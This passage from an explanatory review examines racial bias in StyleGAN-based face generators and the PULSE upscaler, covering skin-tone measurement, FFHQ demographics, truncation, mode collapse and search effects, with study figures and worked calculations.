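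Even careful annotators often disagree by a step. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. On a sample of 1,000 people, they chose the same Monk tone 38.8 percent of the time and came within one step 88 percent of the time. This agreement is good enough to tell light skin from dark, but not to detect a small shift. Matias and colleagues also warn that in intense light a person with tone 10, the darkest, can look like tone 3. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) write that annotators' judgements vary with their cultural background and with the race they perceive.

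### One person in many photographs

Software avoids disagreements between annotators, but it can measure only the colours the photograph recorded. Howard and colleagues had pictures of the same volunteers from many cameras, some taken on one day and others over several years. All came from one test centre with standard office lighting. Even so, the measured lightness of a single person's face spanned 38 or 39 points on average, three times the gap between the two racial groups.

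Across these photographs, the correlation with the colormeter was only 0.45. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers used pictures from one day and adjusted for the camera, and to 0.92 when they used pictures from a single camera and corrected them using a plain grey background. Steady lighting alone is not enough, because differences between cameras were a major source of error. Photographs from the internet, such as those in FFHQ, rarely have a grey background or any record of the light. A colormeter, which *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) uses on both the face and the hands, avoids the problem but requires the person to be present.

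Matias and colleagues tested how well software can assign Monk tones to uncontrolled photographs. One existing tool based on pixel colour was right 12 percent of the time on their test set, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Their own network, SkinToneNet, chose the right tone 43 percent of the time. With each tone weighted equally, it came within one step in 90 percent of cases when given the whole image, but in only 76 percent when given just the skin. The surroundings helped, as they had helped TRUST. However, the "right" tone is the one an annotator chose from photographs, so the network may have learned the annotator's mistakes. The team also used SkinToneNet to audit popular face datasets and found that dark tones were scarce.

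### Colour and perceived race need separate measurements

PULSE's matching rule constrains a face's average colour much more tightly than the shape of its nose or mouth. Viewers might therefore assign the upscaled face to a different racial category even though its average colour has hardly changed, and measuring skin tone alone would miss most of this shift.

Asking people to rate the skin tone does not solve this. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which a face's race affected how people perceived its colour. Someone who sees European features in a PULSE output may therefore describe the skin as lighter than the pixels are.

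Skin tone also separates some groups much better than others. In 739 studio portraits of people who had stated their own ethnicity, Thong and colleagues found that lightness (L*) was enough to tell the Black and White groups apart, but the Latino and White groups had about the same lightness. If PULSE turned a Latina woman into a White woman, L* might not change at all. A portrait editor could also lighten someone's skin without changing the racial category that viewers choose.

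Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, measured only skin tone, not perceived race, in generated portraits because they did not want to treat race as a biological or visually stable category. This is a reasonable precaution in general, but for PULSE it would leave out the change that people objected to, and perceived race can be recorded without treating race as biological or visually stable.

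Poor measurements of skin tone can also make race look more important than it is. Howard and colleagues showed this by simulating face recognition scores that depended on gender, age and the colormeter's reading of skin lightness, but not on race. They then fitted statistical models to 1,000 random resamples of the data to see which factors the models would include. With the colormeter readings, 97 percent of the models included lightness and 17 percent included race. With lightness taken from the varied photographs, only 29 percent included lightness, while 99.6 percent included race.

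## How StyleGAN reproduces the make-up of its training faces

An ideal GAN produces each kind of face as often as it occurs in the training photographs. Checking whether StyleGAN does this requires counting each kind of face in FFHQ and among faces StyleGAN generates at random, without a search such as PULSE's. Researchers have labelled FFHQ faces in different ways, and their counts of Black faces differ by more than a factor of two.

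### Who is in FFHQ

For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues showed 1,000 randomly chosen FFHQ photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers could label the person as Black, white or neither, or say they couldn't tell. By their labels, FFHQ is 69 percent white, 4 percent Black and 27 percent neither, a category that includes Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people. If the sample is typical, about 2,800 of FFHQ's 70,000 photographs show Black people.

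Three workers labelled each image. Every batch contained ten hidden test questions with obvious answers, each appearing twice. The team discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than eight right or answered fewer than eight consistently. Even so, when the workers labelled 1,000 images from FairFace, they agreed with the dataset's own labels only 76 percent of the time. They confused Black and white faces with each other least often, so the team merged all the other categories into one.

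Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias Effects on Face Image Synthesis*, labelled all 70,000 FFHQ photographs as Caucasian, Latin, African or Asian. They found Latin, African and Middle Eastern faces hard to tell apart and compared the task to guessing someone's nationality. The dataset's white majority is not disputed. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, puts it at about 70 percent and says FFHQ is still the industry standard for training image generators.

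### Counts of generated faces

Two months before the Obama picture, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2020) published the first count of generated faces, *Analyzing demographic bias in artificially generated facial pictures*. They generated 10,000 faces and found that young people, especially white women, were overrepresented. Menon and colleagues quote the study's racial breakdown in their revised paper: 72.6 percent White, 13.8 percent Asian, 10.1 percent Black and 3.4 percent Indian. They thought it confirmed their impression that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than faces of people of color.

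The share of Black faces in these figures is two and a half times that in the crowd workers' labels for FFHQ, probably because the two studies used different categories rather than because StyleGAN produces so many more Black faces. Salminen's four categories are White, Asian, Black and Indian, so a Latino or Middle Eastern face has to count as one of these. Maluleke's workers would have labelled the same face "neither". This also affects the white shares, so the difference between 69 and 72.6 percent does not show that StyleGAN exaggerates the majority.

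A fair comparison requires labelling the training photographs and the generated faces in the same way. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the four categories that Salminen's team used, then ran it on FFHQ and on 400,000 faces from DiscoFaceGAN, another generator trained on FFHQ. The classifier labelled 10.7 percent of the training photographs as Black and 66.9 percent as white, compared with 10.4 percent and 69.6 percent of the generated faces.

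For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, NVIDIA's third version of StyleGAN, to test police software. A classifier based on FairFace labelled 5 percent of the faces as Black, compared with 12.1 percent of the US population in the 2020 census, so the team resampled them to match US demographics.

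All figures in the table are percentages.

| Faces | Labels from | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Neither Black nor white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 1,000 photographs | Crowd workers | 69 | 4 | – | – | 27 |
| FFHQ | Huber's classifier | 66.9 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 14.9* | – |
| DiscoFaceGAN, 400,000 faces | Huber's classifier | 69.6 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 7.7 | – |
| StyleGAN, 10,000 faces | Salminen's count | 72.6 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 3.4 | – |
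| StyleGAN3, 50,000 faces | FairFace classifier | 73 | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

*Probably a misprint, because the row adds up to 107. A value of 7.6 would bring it to 100.

The two figures for Black faces in FFHQ, 4 and 10.7 percent, are too far apart for chance. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points at 4 percent. However, small labelling errors have a large effect on a small group. Suppose the true share is 4 percent and a classifier mislabels 5 percent of Black faces as something else and 5 percent of all other faces as Black. It then finds

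0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 96 = 8.6 percent

which is more than double the truth. Huber's classifier was right 91 percent of the time on its test images, so errors of this size are plausible. The crowd workers could also have been too sparing with the label "Black". Either way, a percentage from one labelling method says little about a percentage from another.

### An experiment with controlled shares

Maluleke and colleagues also assembled three training sets of 12,000 images each from FairFace photographs of Black and white people, with 80, 50 and 20 percent Black faces. They trained a separate copy of StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small training sets, on each set at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Apart from the photographs, the training was identical.

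Crowd workers then labelled 1,000 random faces from each generator, using the same four answers as before. The team left out faces that the workers called neither Black nor white or could not place, and calculated the Black share of the rest. For a share p among n faces, the 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a generator reproduces the make-up of its training set, the training share should usually fall inside this interval. The team did the same for a generator trained on FFHQ, where Black faces make up 5.5 percent (4 of every 73) of the faces that are either Black or white.

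| Training set | Black share in training (%) | Black share in output (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, mostly white | 20 | 20.7 | 17.6–23.8 |
| FairFace, balanced | 50 | 51.3 | 47.6–55.0 |
| FairFace, mostly Black | 80 | 78.4 | 75.3–81.5 |
| FFHQ | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.0–7.4 |

All four training shares lie within the intervals, and no output share differs from its training share by more than 1.6 percentage points. Maluleke and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN2-ADA preserves the racial make-up of its training data. They call this data distribution bias, because the imbalance comes from the training photographs and the algorithm reproduces it.

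The excluded faces are a possible weakness. The widths of the intervals imply that only about 650 to 720 of each 1,000 faces remained, even though the FairFace sets contained only faces that the dataset labels Black or white. Many of the excluded faces were probably bad images. When the team ranked 3,000 generated faces by quality, workers could not tell the race of 41 percent of those in the lowest quarter, compared with 3 percent in the highest. If the generators had garbled Black faces more often than white ones, the exclusions should have lowered the Black share of the remaining faces, but there is no sign of that.

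The intervals are also wide for a small group. With FFHQ, the Black share could have fallen from 5.5 to 4.0 percent, a loss of more than a quarter, without the experiment detecting it. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, found a loss of about that size. They ran classifiers on FFHQ and on 10,000 faces from StyleGAN2, and scored how far each attribute was from an even split:

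score = p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p))

Here p is the share of faces with the attribute, and a score of zero means that exactly half the faces have it. The score for Black faces was 0.576 in FFHQ and 0.603 in the output. If the team used natural logarithms, as in this formula, the Black share fell from 2.5 to 1.8 percent, while the white share rose from about 64 to 67 percent. All seven attributes they tested, including age and eyeglasses, were less evenly split in the output than in FFHQ.

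Tan's result and Maluleke's therefore hardly conflict. Using a classifier, Huber's team found a similar rise of nearly three points in the white share, and concluded that generators mostly copy their training distribution but might slightly amplify its imbalance. A classifier that labels generated faces slightly differently from photographs could also produce a change of this size. Jain and colleagues, whose work Maluleke's team cites, found stronger amplification.

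Any drift in skin colour between the training faces and the generated ones may come from the discriminator. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) reports that StyleGAN3's discriminator gives higher scores to lighter faces, and that the number of such faces in FFHQ does not explain this. Such scoring would push the generator toward lighter skin. In Maluleke's experiment this effect must have been weak or absent, because the generator trained on mostly Black faces still produced 78 percent Black faces.

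None of these comparisons included the model PULSE uses, the first StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. If it behaves like its successors, crowd workers would label roughly one in 25 of its random faces as Black, and most of that imbalance was already in the training photographs.

### How truncation removes minority faces

These shares can change a great deal after training, through a setting called truncation. Karras and colleagues describe it as a remedy for a general weakness of generators, which learn rare kinds of image poorly because they see few examples. Truncation avoids the rare regions of the latent space by moving every latent vector toward the average one. If w is a vector from StyleGAN's mapping network and w̄ is the average of all such vectors, the generator receives

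w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The number ψ (psi) sets the strength of the truncation. At 1 nothing changes, at 0.5 every vector moves halfway to the average, and at 0 the generator produces the same average face every time.

Truncation does make images cleaner. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) traces visible defects, such as flower-like patches on a head, to latent vectors with unusually large values, which truncation shrinks. But a vector can also be far from the average because it encodes an uncommon kind of face. Karras and colleagues made ψ negative, which moves a vector to the other side of the average and turns the face into its opposite. Gender, age, colouring, hair length and glasses often flipped.

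A simplified example shows why minorities disappear first. Suppose a single direction in the latent space determines whether viewers see a face as Black, and positions along it follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 4 percent of faces look Black, they are the ones beyond 1.75. At ψ = 0.5, every position is halved, so only the faces that started beyond 3.5, about 0.02 percent of the total, still look Black.

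| Minority share without truncation | ψ = 0.75 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 13% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average lies on the majority's side because each group counts toward it in proportion to its size. Moving toward the average therefore takes minority faces across the boundary but keeps majority faces on their own side. With two equal groups, the average falls on the boundary, and in this example the shares stay the same until ψ reaches zero. Real latent spaces have many directions and no sharp boundaries, so the example's exact numbers mean little.

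Maluleke and colleagues trained a generator on FFHQ and had crowd workers label the race of the faces it produced. The workers labelled 4 percent of the faces as Black without truncation and 0 percent at ψ = 0.5. The share labelled white rose as truncation increased. To test more settings, the team trained a classifier that agreed with the FairFace labels 84 percent of the time, and ran it on 10,000 faces at each of 11 values of ψ from 0 (full truncation) to 1 (no truncation). The faces became steadily less diverse as truncation increased, in line with the crowd workers' labels.

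They then repeated the test with the generator trained on 80 percent Black faces, and more truncation now gave more Black faces and fewer white ones. Maluleke and colleagues call this symmetric algorithmic bias, meaning that the algorithm favours whichever group is in the majority. Because FFHQ has a white majority, truncation reduces the share of people of colour in the output of generators trained on it.

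Truncation may be why Cuellar's StyleGAN3 faces were only 5 percent Black, half the share in Salminen's count. Cuellar and colleagues used a ψ of 0.7 and described 0.5 and 0.7 as common choices. The two counts also differ in other ways, so truncation may not fully explain the gap. Karras and colleagues also used 0.7 for the sample faces in the StyleGAN paper, but only in the layers up to 32 by 32 pixels. The finer layers carry most of the colour scheme, so leaving them untruncated should change skin tone less than truncating every layer would.

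Truncation probably does not explain why PULSE turned Obama white, because PULSE does not use it and keeps latent vectors on a sphere, which prevents them from shrinking toward the average. Truncation matters more when people use StyleGAN to make sample faces or training data. Maluleke and colleagues suggest testing whether guidance, a diffusion-model setting that also trades variety for quality, has the same effect.

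### Which faces raters prefer

Developers use truncation because people like the results. Maluleke and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of generated faces, asked which was more likely to be fake, and counted the other as preferred. Faces made at ψ = 0.5 were preferred in 58.7 percent of comparisons with faces made without truncation, and in 52.5 percent of comparisons with faces made at ψ = 0.75.

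In contrast, *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) reports that truncation at 0.5 worsened StyleGAN2's Fréchet inception distance, an automatic measure, from about 37 to 81. This distance is calculated over whole collections of images, so it reflects missing variety that a person comparing two faces cannot see, such as a generator no longer producing Black people.

The workers also preferred generators trained on more white faces. The generator trained on 80 percent white faces won 53.9 percent of comparisons against the one trained on 80 percent Black faces. The two generators had almost the same Fréchet distances, at 5.60 and 5.68. To test whether the generators caused this preference, the team had workers make 1,700 comparisons between real photographs of Black and white people from FairFace. The white person's photograph won 55.2 percent of the time (±2.3 points).

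That preference is large enough to explain the generators' scores. It matters only when one face in a pair is white and the other is Black. If workers had no other preference, generator A should beat generator B in

50 + 5.2 × (white share of A − white share of B)

percent of comparisons, with the shares written as fractions. This ignores the faces that workers placed in neither group, but the predictions come close to the results.

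| Generators compared, by white share of training set | Predicted wins for the first (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 20% | 53.1 | 53.9 ± 1.0 |
| 80% against 50% | 51.6 | 52.0 ± 1.0 |
| 50% against 20% | 51.6 | 51.0 ± 1.0 |

The comparisons therefore give no good evidence that StyleGAN draws white faces better than Black ones. The cause of the workers' preference is unclear. FairFace's photographs of Black people could be lower in quality, perhaps because of how cameras record dark skin. The workers might also judge faces of their own race more favourably, but the team did not record the workers' race.

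A larger share of white faces can't fully explain why people prefer truncated images. Even if truncation made every face white, raising the white share by 31 points from FFHQ's 69 percent, the formula would predict a win rate of only 51.6 percent, not 58.7. Most of the preference must come from cleaner images. A developer who picks the setting that people like best will still unintentionally get a generator that leaves out Black faces.

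This bias is less likely to affect the finding that StyleGAN preserves the racial shares of its training data, because workers named the race of a single face and did not judge its quality. If workers had tended to label faces they were unsure about as white, this would have lowered the Black share in all four rows of the results, but that share was slightly above the training share in three of them.

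Comparing faces within one race also avoids much of the problem, because a general preference for white faces does not change how Black faces rank against each other. Maluleke and colleagues ranked the 3,000 generated faces using 54,000 paired comparisons. Of the 25 highest-ranked Black faces, 19 came from the generator trained on mostly Black faces and two from the one trained on mostly white faces. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the generator trained on mostly white faces and none from the one trained on mostly Black faces.

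Part of this is because each generator had produced more faces of its majority group. After the team corrected for that, the generator trained mostly on a race still had the larger share of that race's top faces, at 57 percent for Black faces and 62 percent for white faces. But this lead depends on a few images, and among the top 500 of each race the corrected shares were nearly equal. A larger training share may improve a group's best faces but have little effect on the rest.

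*Are GANs Biased?* reports preliminary evidence that GANs produce worse images of people with darker skin. It too measures quality by whether crowd workers think a face is real, so the result could reflect the workers' expectations as well as the images.

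## Mode collapse and how much of the bias it explains

The successors of StyleGAN roughly keep the racial shares of their training photographs, but in some older GANs most of a minority group's share disappeared from the output. Mode collapse was an early explanation for the Obama picture. A mode is a cluster of similar images in the training data, such as photographs of elderly men with glasses. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, distinguish mode collapse in the narrow sense, where a generator makes only a limited range of images, from mode dropping, where whole subsets of the training data are missing from its output. Mode dropping is the main concern for racial bias, though researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

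### Why omitting a small group costs little

In a GAN, the discriminator tries to raise the quantity V and the generator tries to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that against the best possible discriminator, V becomes

C(G) = −ln 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If m is the average of the two distributions, then

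JSD = ½ Σ p_data ln(p_data/m) + ½ Σ p_g ln(p_g/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the generator's output matches the training data exactly, and ln 2 (about 0.693) nats when the two do not overlap. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Suppose one group makes up 4 percent of the training faces, which is the share of Black faces that crowd workers found in FFHQ. If the generator never produces this group, the two groups have shares of 0.96 and 0.04 in the data, 1 and 0 in the output, and 0.98 and 0.02 in the average. The divergence is

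½ [0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.02)] + ½ ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.014 nats

or 2 percent of the maximum. Omitting a group that makes up 20 percent of the data would cost 0.075 nats, and omitting half the data 0.216. Partial losses are cheaper still. A generator that produces the small group half as often as it should, at 2 percent, pays only 0.0018 nats.

The example assumes an ideal discriminator, two groups that do not overlap, and an otherwise perfect generator. If some faces could belong to either group, the penalty for the omission would be even smaller.

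A real generator has limited capacity, so it may gain more from improving hair and skin in the other 96 percent of faces than from learning to draw the missing ones. It also gets very little feedback about the omission. For the faces it produces, the ideal discriminator's estimate of the probability that they are real is 0.96/1.96, or 0.49, close to the 0.50 that a perfect generator would get. The estimate for the missing faces would be 1, but the generator learns only from scores on its own images, none of which show this group. *Inclusive GAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same asymmetry, in which training draws each generated image toward some mode but doesn't ensure that every mode attracts an image.

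The formula for C(G) comes from the version of the game that *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls interesting mostly for theoretical analysis. In practice, generators usually maximise log D(G(z)), which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended because it gives stronger feedback early in training. StyleGAN does this too. According to *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020), this choice makes dropping more likely, because the loss is related to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

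Σ p_g ln(p_g/p_data)

This quantity is large when the generator makes images unlike any in the data, but small when it leaves out some of the data. In the 4 percent example it is ln(1/0.96), or 0.041. Swapping p_g and p_data gives the forward divergence, which is infinite here because p_g is zero for the missing group. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the training data minimise the forward version, which heavily penalises leaving out any group.

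Huang and colleagues point out that, in practice, a discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, so a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary, wherever that is easiest. Their alternative loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect puts a boundary around every real image. They tested both losses on pictures of three handwritten digits, in which all 1,000 combinations were equally common. The generator produced 693 of them with the standard loss and all 1,000 with the new one. A GAN can therefore drop modes even when its training data is balanced.

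### Mode collapse on unbalanced data

Yu and colleagues argue that minority groups are the most likely to disappear because they are rare by definition and few generated images resemble them. In their experiments on celebrity photographs, minority groups with varied appearances had worse coverage than others. They changed StyleGAN2's training so that it also finds the generated image closest to each real photograph and makes that image more like the photograph. Developers can apply this step only to a chosen minority.

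Factors other than group size also matter. *RepFair-GAN* (2022) reports an experiment with two groups of house-number images, in which the discriminator gave larger gradients for one group. Gradients are the signals used to update the generator, and the group with larger ones made up 60 percent of the output. The researchers suggest that the generator moves toward whichever group has the larger gradients.

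The loss of a minority group can also be harder to notice than an ordinary collapse, because the usual warning sign may be absent. In an ordinary collapse, the spectral norms of the discriminator's layers, which measure how much each layer can magnify its input, tend to explode. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports no such explosion when individual classes collapsed on unbalanced data.

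Newer training methods have not eliminated mode collapse. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls it the central concern with adversarial training, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that weak discriminators may fail to detect it.

### How researchers detect missing variety

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate a generator's variety by finding how large a batch of its images must be before duplicates become likely. Their test uses the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and in general a random sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of faces, used software to select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed essentially the same face. If batches of s images contain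 a duplicate about half the time, the generator makes roughly s² different images.

For DCGAN, an early and simple GAN, a batch of 400 faces was enough to find duplicates. This suggests that it can produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so celebrity photographs in its training set. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the GAN had not simply memorised them. A different design needed batches of 1,000, which suggests a million distinct faces. Variety also grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as theory had predicted.

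Arora and Zhang then tested another GAN, trained on a dataset of small photographs with 6,000 images of each of ten kinds of object. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but only in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and ships. The estimated variety was therefore a hundred times greater for aeroplanes and ships, although every kind of object had the same number of images in the dataset.

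A generator that makes one image 10 percent of the time would fail the test even if its other images were highly varied. More importantly for racial bias, the test does not show which kinds of faces are missing. If a generator lost 4 percent of its distinct faces, the batch size needed to find a duplicate would fall by only 2 percent.

StyleGAN also generates similar faces repeatedly, to some extent. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) examined 10 million faces from a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ. The 24 faces with the largest number of close neighbours, as measured by face recognition software, all looked very similar.

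Many researchers score generators on precision and recall. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) defines precision as the ability to generate plausible images and recall as the ability to cover the full diversity of the data. Standard recall only checks whether each kind of image occurs at all, so it can miss a decline in a minority's share. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) demonstrates this by replacing more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros in a set of 10,000 generated digits. Standard recall did not change until the digits 1 to 9 had disappeared completely. A generator could therefore have perfect recall even if its share of Black faces fell from 4 percent to 1 percent.

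In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used software that labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes to compare 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. It drew convincing churches without these objects, rather than blurring or distorting them, so someone looking at individual pictures would see nothing wrong.

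Better generators omitted less. Bau and colleagues combined the differences between real and generated images of bedrooms into a single distance, which was 428 for an older GAN, 85 for ProGAN (NVIDIA's predecessor to StyleGAN) and 23 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN's images still contained too few doors, wardrobes and people.

### The engineering faculty experiment

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect Imaganation*, tested whether GANs lose women and people of colour when the training data contain few of them. They collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors from the websites of 47 highly ranked US universities and cropped them to faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained DCGAN and ProGAN three times each and took 50 faces from each run, or 150 per architecture. They compared these with 50 of the original photographs.

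The team recruited 234 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 50 faces from one set, plus two easy ones as a check. Workers classed skin colour as "non-white", "white" or "can't tell", and gender as mostly masculine features, mostly feminine features or neither. Each face took the majority answer as its label.

Workers labelled 24 percent of the original photographs as non-white, compared with 11.33 percent of ProGAN's faces and 1.33 percent of DCGAN's. The share of feminine faces fell from 20 to 6.67 percent with DCGAN, but ProGAN showed no clear collapse on gender.

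These percentages correspond to 12 of the 50 photographs, 17 of ProGAN's 150 faces and 2 of DCGAN's 150. DCGAN's drop from the original share is far too large to be due to chance. For ProGAN, Jain and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.001, but the same test on these counts gives 0.014. The test reproduces both of their DCGAN values. The original share is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 photographs. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 36 percent, and the lower end is close to ProGAN's share.

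Workers also agreed less about the GANs' non-white faces than about their white ones, but agreed equally well about both in the original photographs. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the GANs drew non-white faces worse. It could also mean that some faces lost the features workers used to recognise them as non-white. The percentages include faces that workers could not classify, so such faces would lower the non-white share.

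A larger test covered only gender. Microsoft's face analysis software labelled 16.5 percent of 5,000 original photographs as female, compared with 11.8 percent of DCGAN's faces. ProGAN's share was only 1.7 points lower than that of the photographs. AdaGAN, which was designed to prevent mode collapse, had the lowest share at 3.9 percent, although many of its images were too poor for the software to classify.

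Jain and colleagues then tried CycleGAN, which starts from an existing photograph and changes its style. They trained it to make celebrities look like engineering professors, using 16,500 photographs of each. In the examples they show, it added glasses and smiles, lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women look more masculine. The racial makeup of the two datasets alone does not explain the lightening, because CelebA, the source of the celebrity photographs, is probably even whiter than the faculty. The team held out 400 photographs for testing but does not report how often the skin became lighter.

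Jain and colleagues also tried a Snapchat filter that they believed used similar technology. It lightened the skin of five of six women of colour by one shade on a cosmetics company's chart. Among six white women, it lightened the skin of two, darkened the skin of two and left two unchanged. The researchers call for more rigorous tests before drawing conclusions about the filter.

### Why StyleGAN2-ADA kept its minorities

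The faculty results contrast with those of Maluleke and colleagues, whose StyleGAN2-ADA generators preserved the racial proportions of their training sets, though the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Faculty experiment | Maluleke's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | DCGAN, ProGAN | StyleGAN2-ADA |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Training photographs | 17,245 | 12,000 |
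| Images processed in training | about 0.86 million | 25 million |
| Generated faces labelled | 150 per design | 1,000 per generator |
| Minority | Non-white skin | Black, among Black and white faces |

Architecture matters, because DCGAN and ProGAN had the same training photographs and labelling procedure, yet DCGAN produced 2 non-white faces out of 150 and ProGAN produced 17. That difference is too large for chance. It also fits Bau's results on bedroom images, where the better generators omitted less.

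Training length may matter as much. Jain and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the dataset, or 862,250 images in total. Maluleke and colleagues used about 29 times as many. ProGAN may have needed more time to learn the less common faces. Stopping each design's training at several points could test this.

Image size is a weaker explanation. Larger images are usually harder to generate, so if size were the only factor, Maluleke's experiment should have shown more collapse. However, small faces are harder to label, which could have affected the faculty results. The amount of training data does not explain the difference either, because Maluleke's training sets were smaller.

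The type of data could matter. A 24 percent non-white minority on an engineering faculty may include people of many backgrounds, with only a few photographs of each, whereas Maluleke's minority was a single category. The labelling also differs, because Maluleke and colleagues excluded faces that workers could not classify, which removes many failed images from the calculation.

Sample size explains some of the uncertainty about ProGAN, but not why non-white faces nearly disappeared with DCGAN. DCGAN probably did collapse, ProGAN may have done so to a lesser extent, and well-trained StyleGAN2 models probably lose little diversity.

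Other counts for StyleGAN2 support this. In *FairStyle*, Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022) ran the same classifiers on FFHQ and on 10,000 generated faces. The share of men was 42 percent in both, while the share of young people fell from 72 to 70 percent and that of faces with glasses from 22 to 20 percent. Tan and colleagues' figures imply that most of the imbalance between white and Black faces was already in the photographs and that StyleGAN2 made it about 1.4 times worse, if their classifier was equally accurate on photographs and generated faces.

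### Faces the generator cannot make and faces the search misses

Evidence for mode collapse has to come from StyleGAN without PULSE's search, because the search can favour a majority by itself. Researchers later studied this effect using pictures of cats and dogs. People who blamed mode collapse for the Obama picture reasoned that FFHQ was more diverse than PULSE's output, but the search selects that output, so it is not a random sample from StyleGAN.

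StyleGAN2, at least, can generate faces of colour, but it rarely does. In *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023) generated 10,000 random faces from a model trained on FFHQ. (This is a different Jain from the one in the faculty experiment.) A classifier labelled more than 6,500 as Caucasian, 171 as African and 26 as Indian. The team then took one face from a group, made small random changes to its latent vector, kept the results that the classifier assigned to the same group, and repeated this from those results. They obtained 50,000 synthetic people for each of six groups without retraining the generator.

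One version of their search used StyleGAN2's ordinary input space, so random sampling could eventually have produced these faces too. It is less certain how many different people the faces show, because a classifier chose the group labels and many faces came from neighbouring latent vectors. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) describes another search that found Black, Indian and Asian faces in an already trained generator.

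Menon and colleagues, the team behind PULSE, wrote only that mode collapse "may exacerbate dataset bias and contribute to the results". The faculty study overstates this when it says the team concluded that the bias came directly from the GAN.

Menon and colleagues reasoned that if StyleGAN contained faces of colour that the search usually missed, enough random starting points should find them. They tried this and saw no effect, but they give no numbers. The result is consistent with both a shortage of such faces in StyleGAN and a search that drifts toward white faces from almost any starting point. Klingemann's images, which came from a different starting point, suggest that the problem lay in the search, although Zentralwerkstatt called them only "marginally better".

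The team also measured how often PULSE found any face that matched the input, running it five times on each of 100 FairFace photographs per racial group. The success rate was 79.2 percent for Black faces, 83.4 percent for white faces and between 87.0 and 90.2 percent for the other five groups. The gap between Black and white faces is small enough that it could be due to chance, and white faces had the second-lowest rate. A success also does not show the race of the face that PULSE returned. A light-skinned face in shadow can match a photograph of a dark-skinned person, so PULSE could succeed every time with a generator that made no Black faces.

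A better test could follow Bau and colleagues, who faced a similar problem. When their method failed to reproduce a real photograph, either the generator could not produce it or the method had not found it. They first tried the method on 100 images made by the generator, for which a perfect match was certain to exist. The method reproduced them almost exactly, so its failures on real photographs were good evidence of gaps in the generator. To keep the task manageable, they searched only the inputs to the generator's later layers. Those layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so the whole generator cannot produce an image that they cannot.

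Researchers could generate random faces with the original StyleGAN, select those that viewers perceive as Black, shrink them to 16 by 16 pixels and run PULSE on them many times. If PULSE still returned mostly white faces, gaps in StyleGAN's range could not be the reason, because StyleGAN had generated the original faces. If PULSE returned Black faces for these inputs but white ones for comparable real photographs, such gaps would become a much more likely explanation. The test would also need generated white faces as a control, because 256 pixels hold so little detail that PULSE could return Black faces for white ones.

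## Why a search for one matching face favours the majority

A search that picks one match for each input can produce lopsided results even if the generator reproduces the make-up of its training set exactly. Several kinds of face usually fit the same few pixels, and if the search always picks the most likely kind, a minority can disappear from the output even though the generator can produce those faces well.

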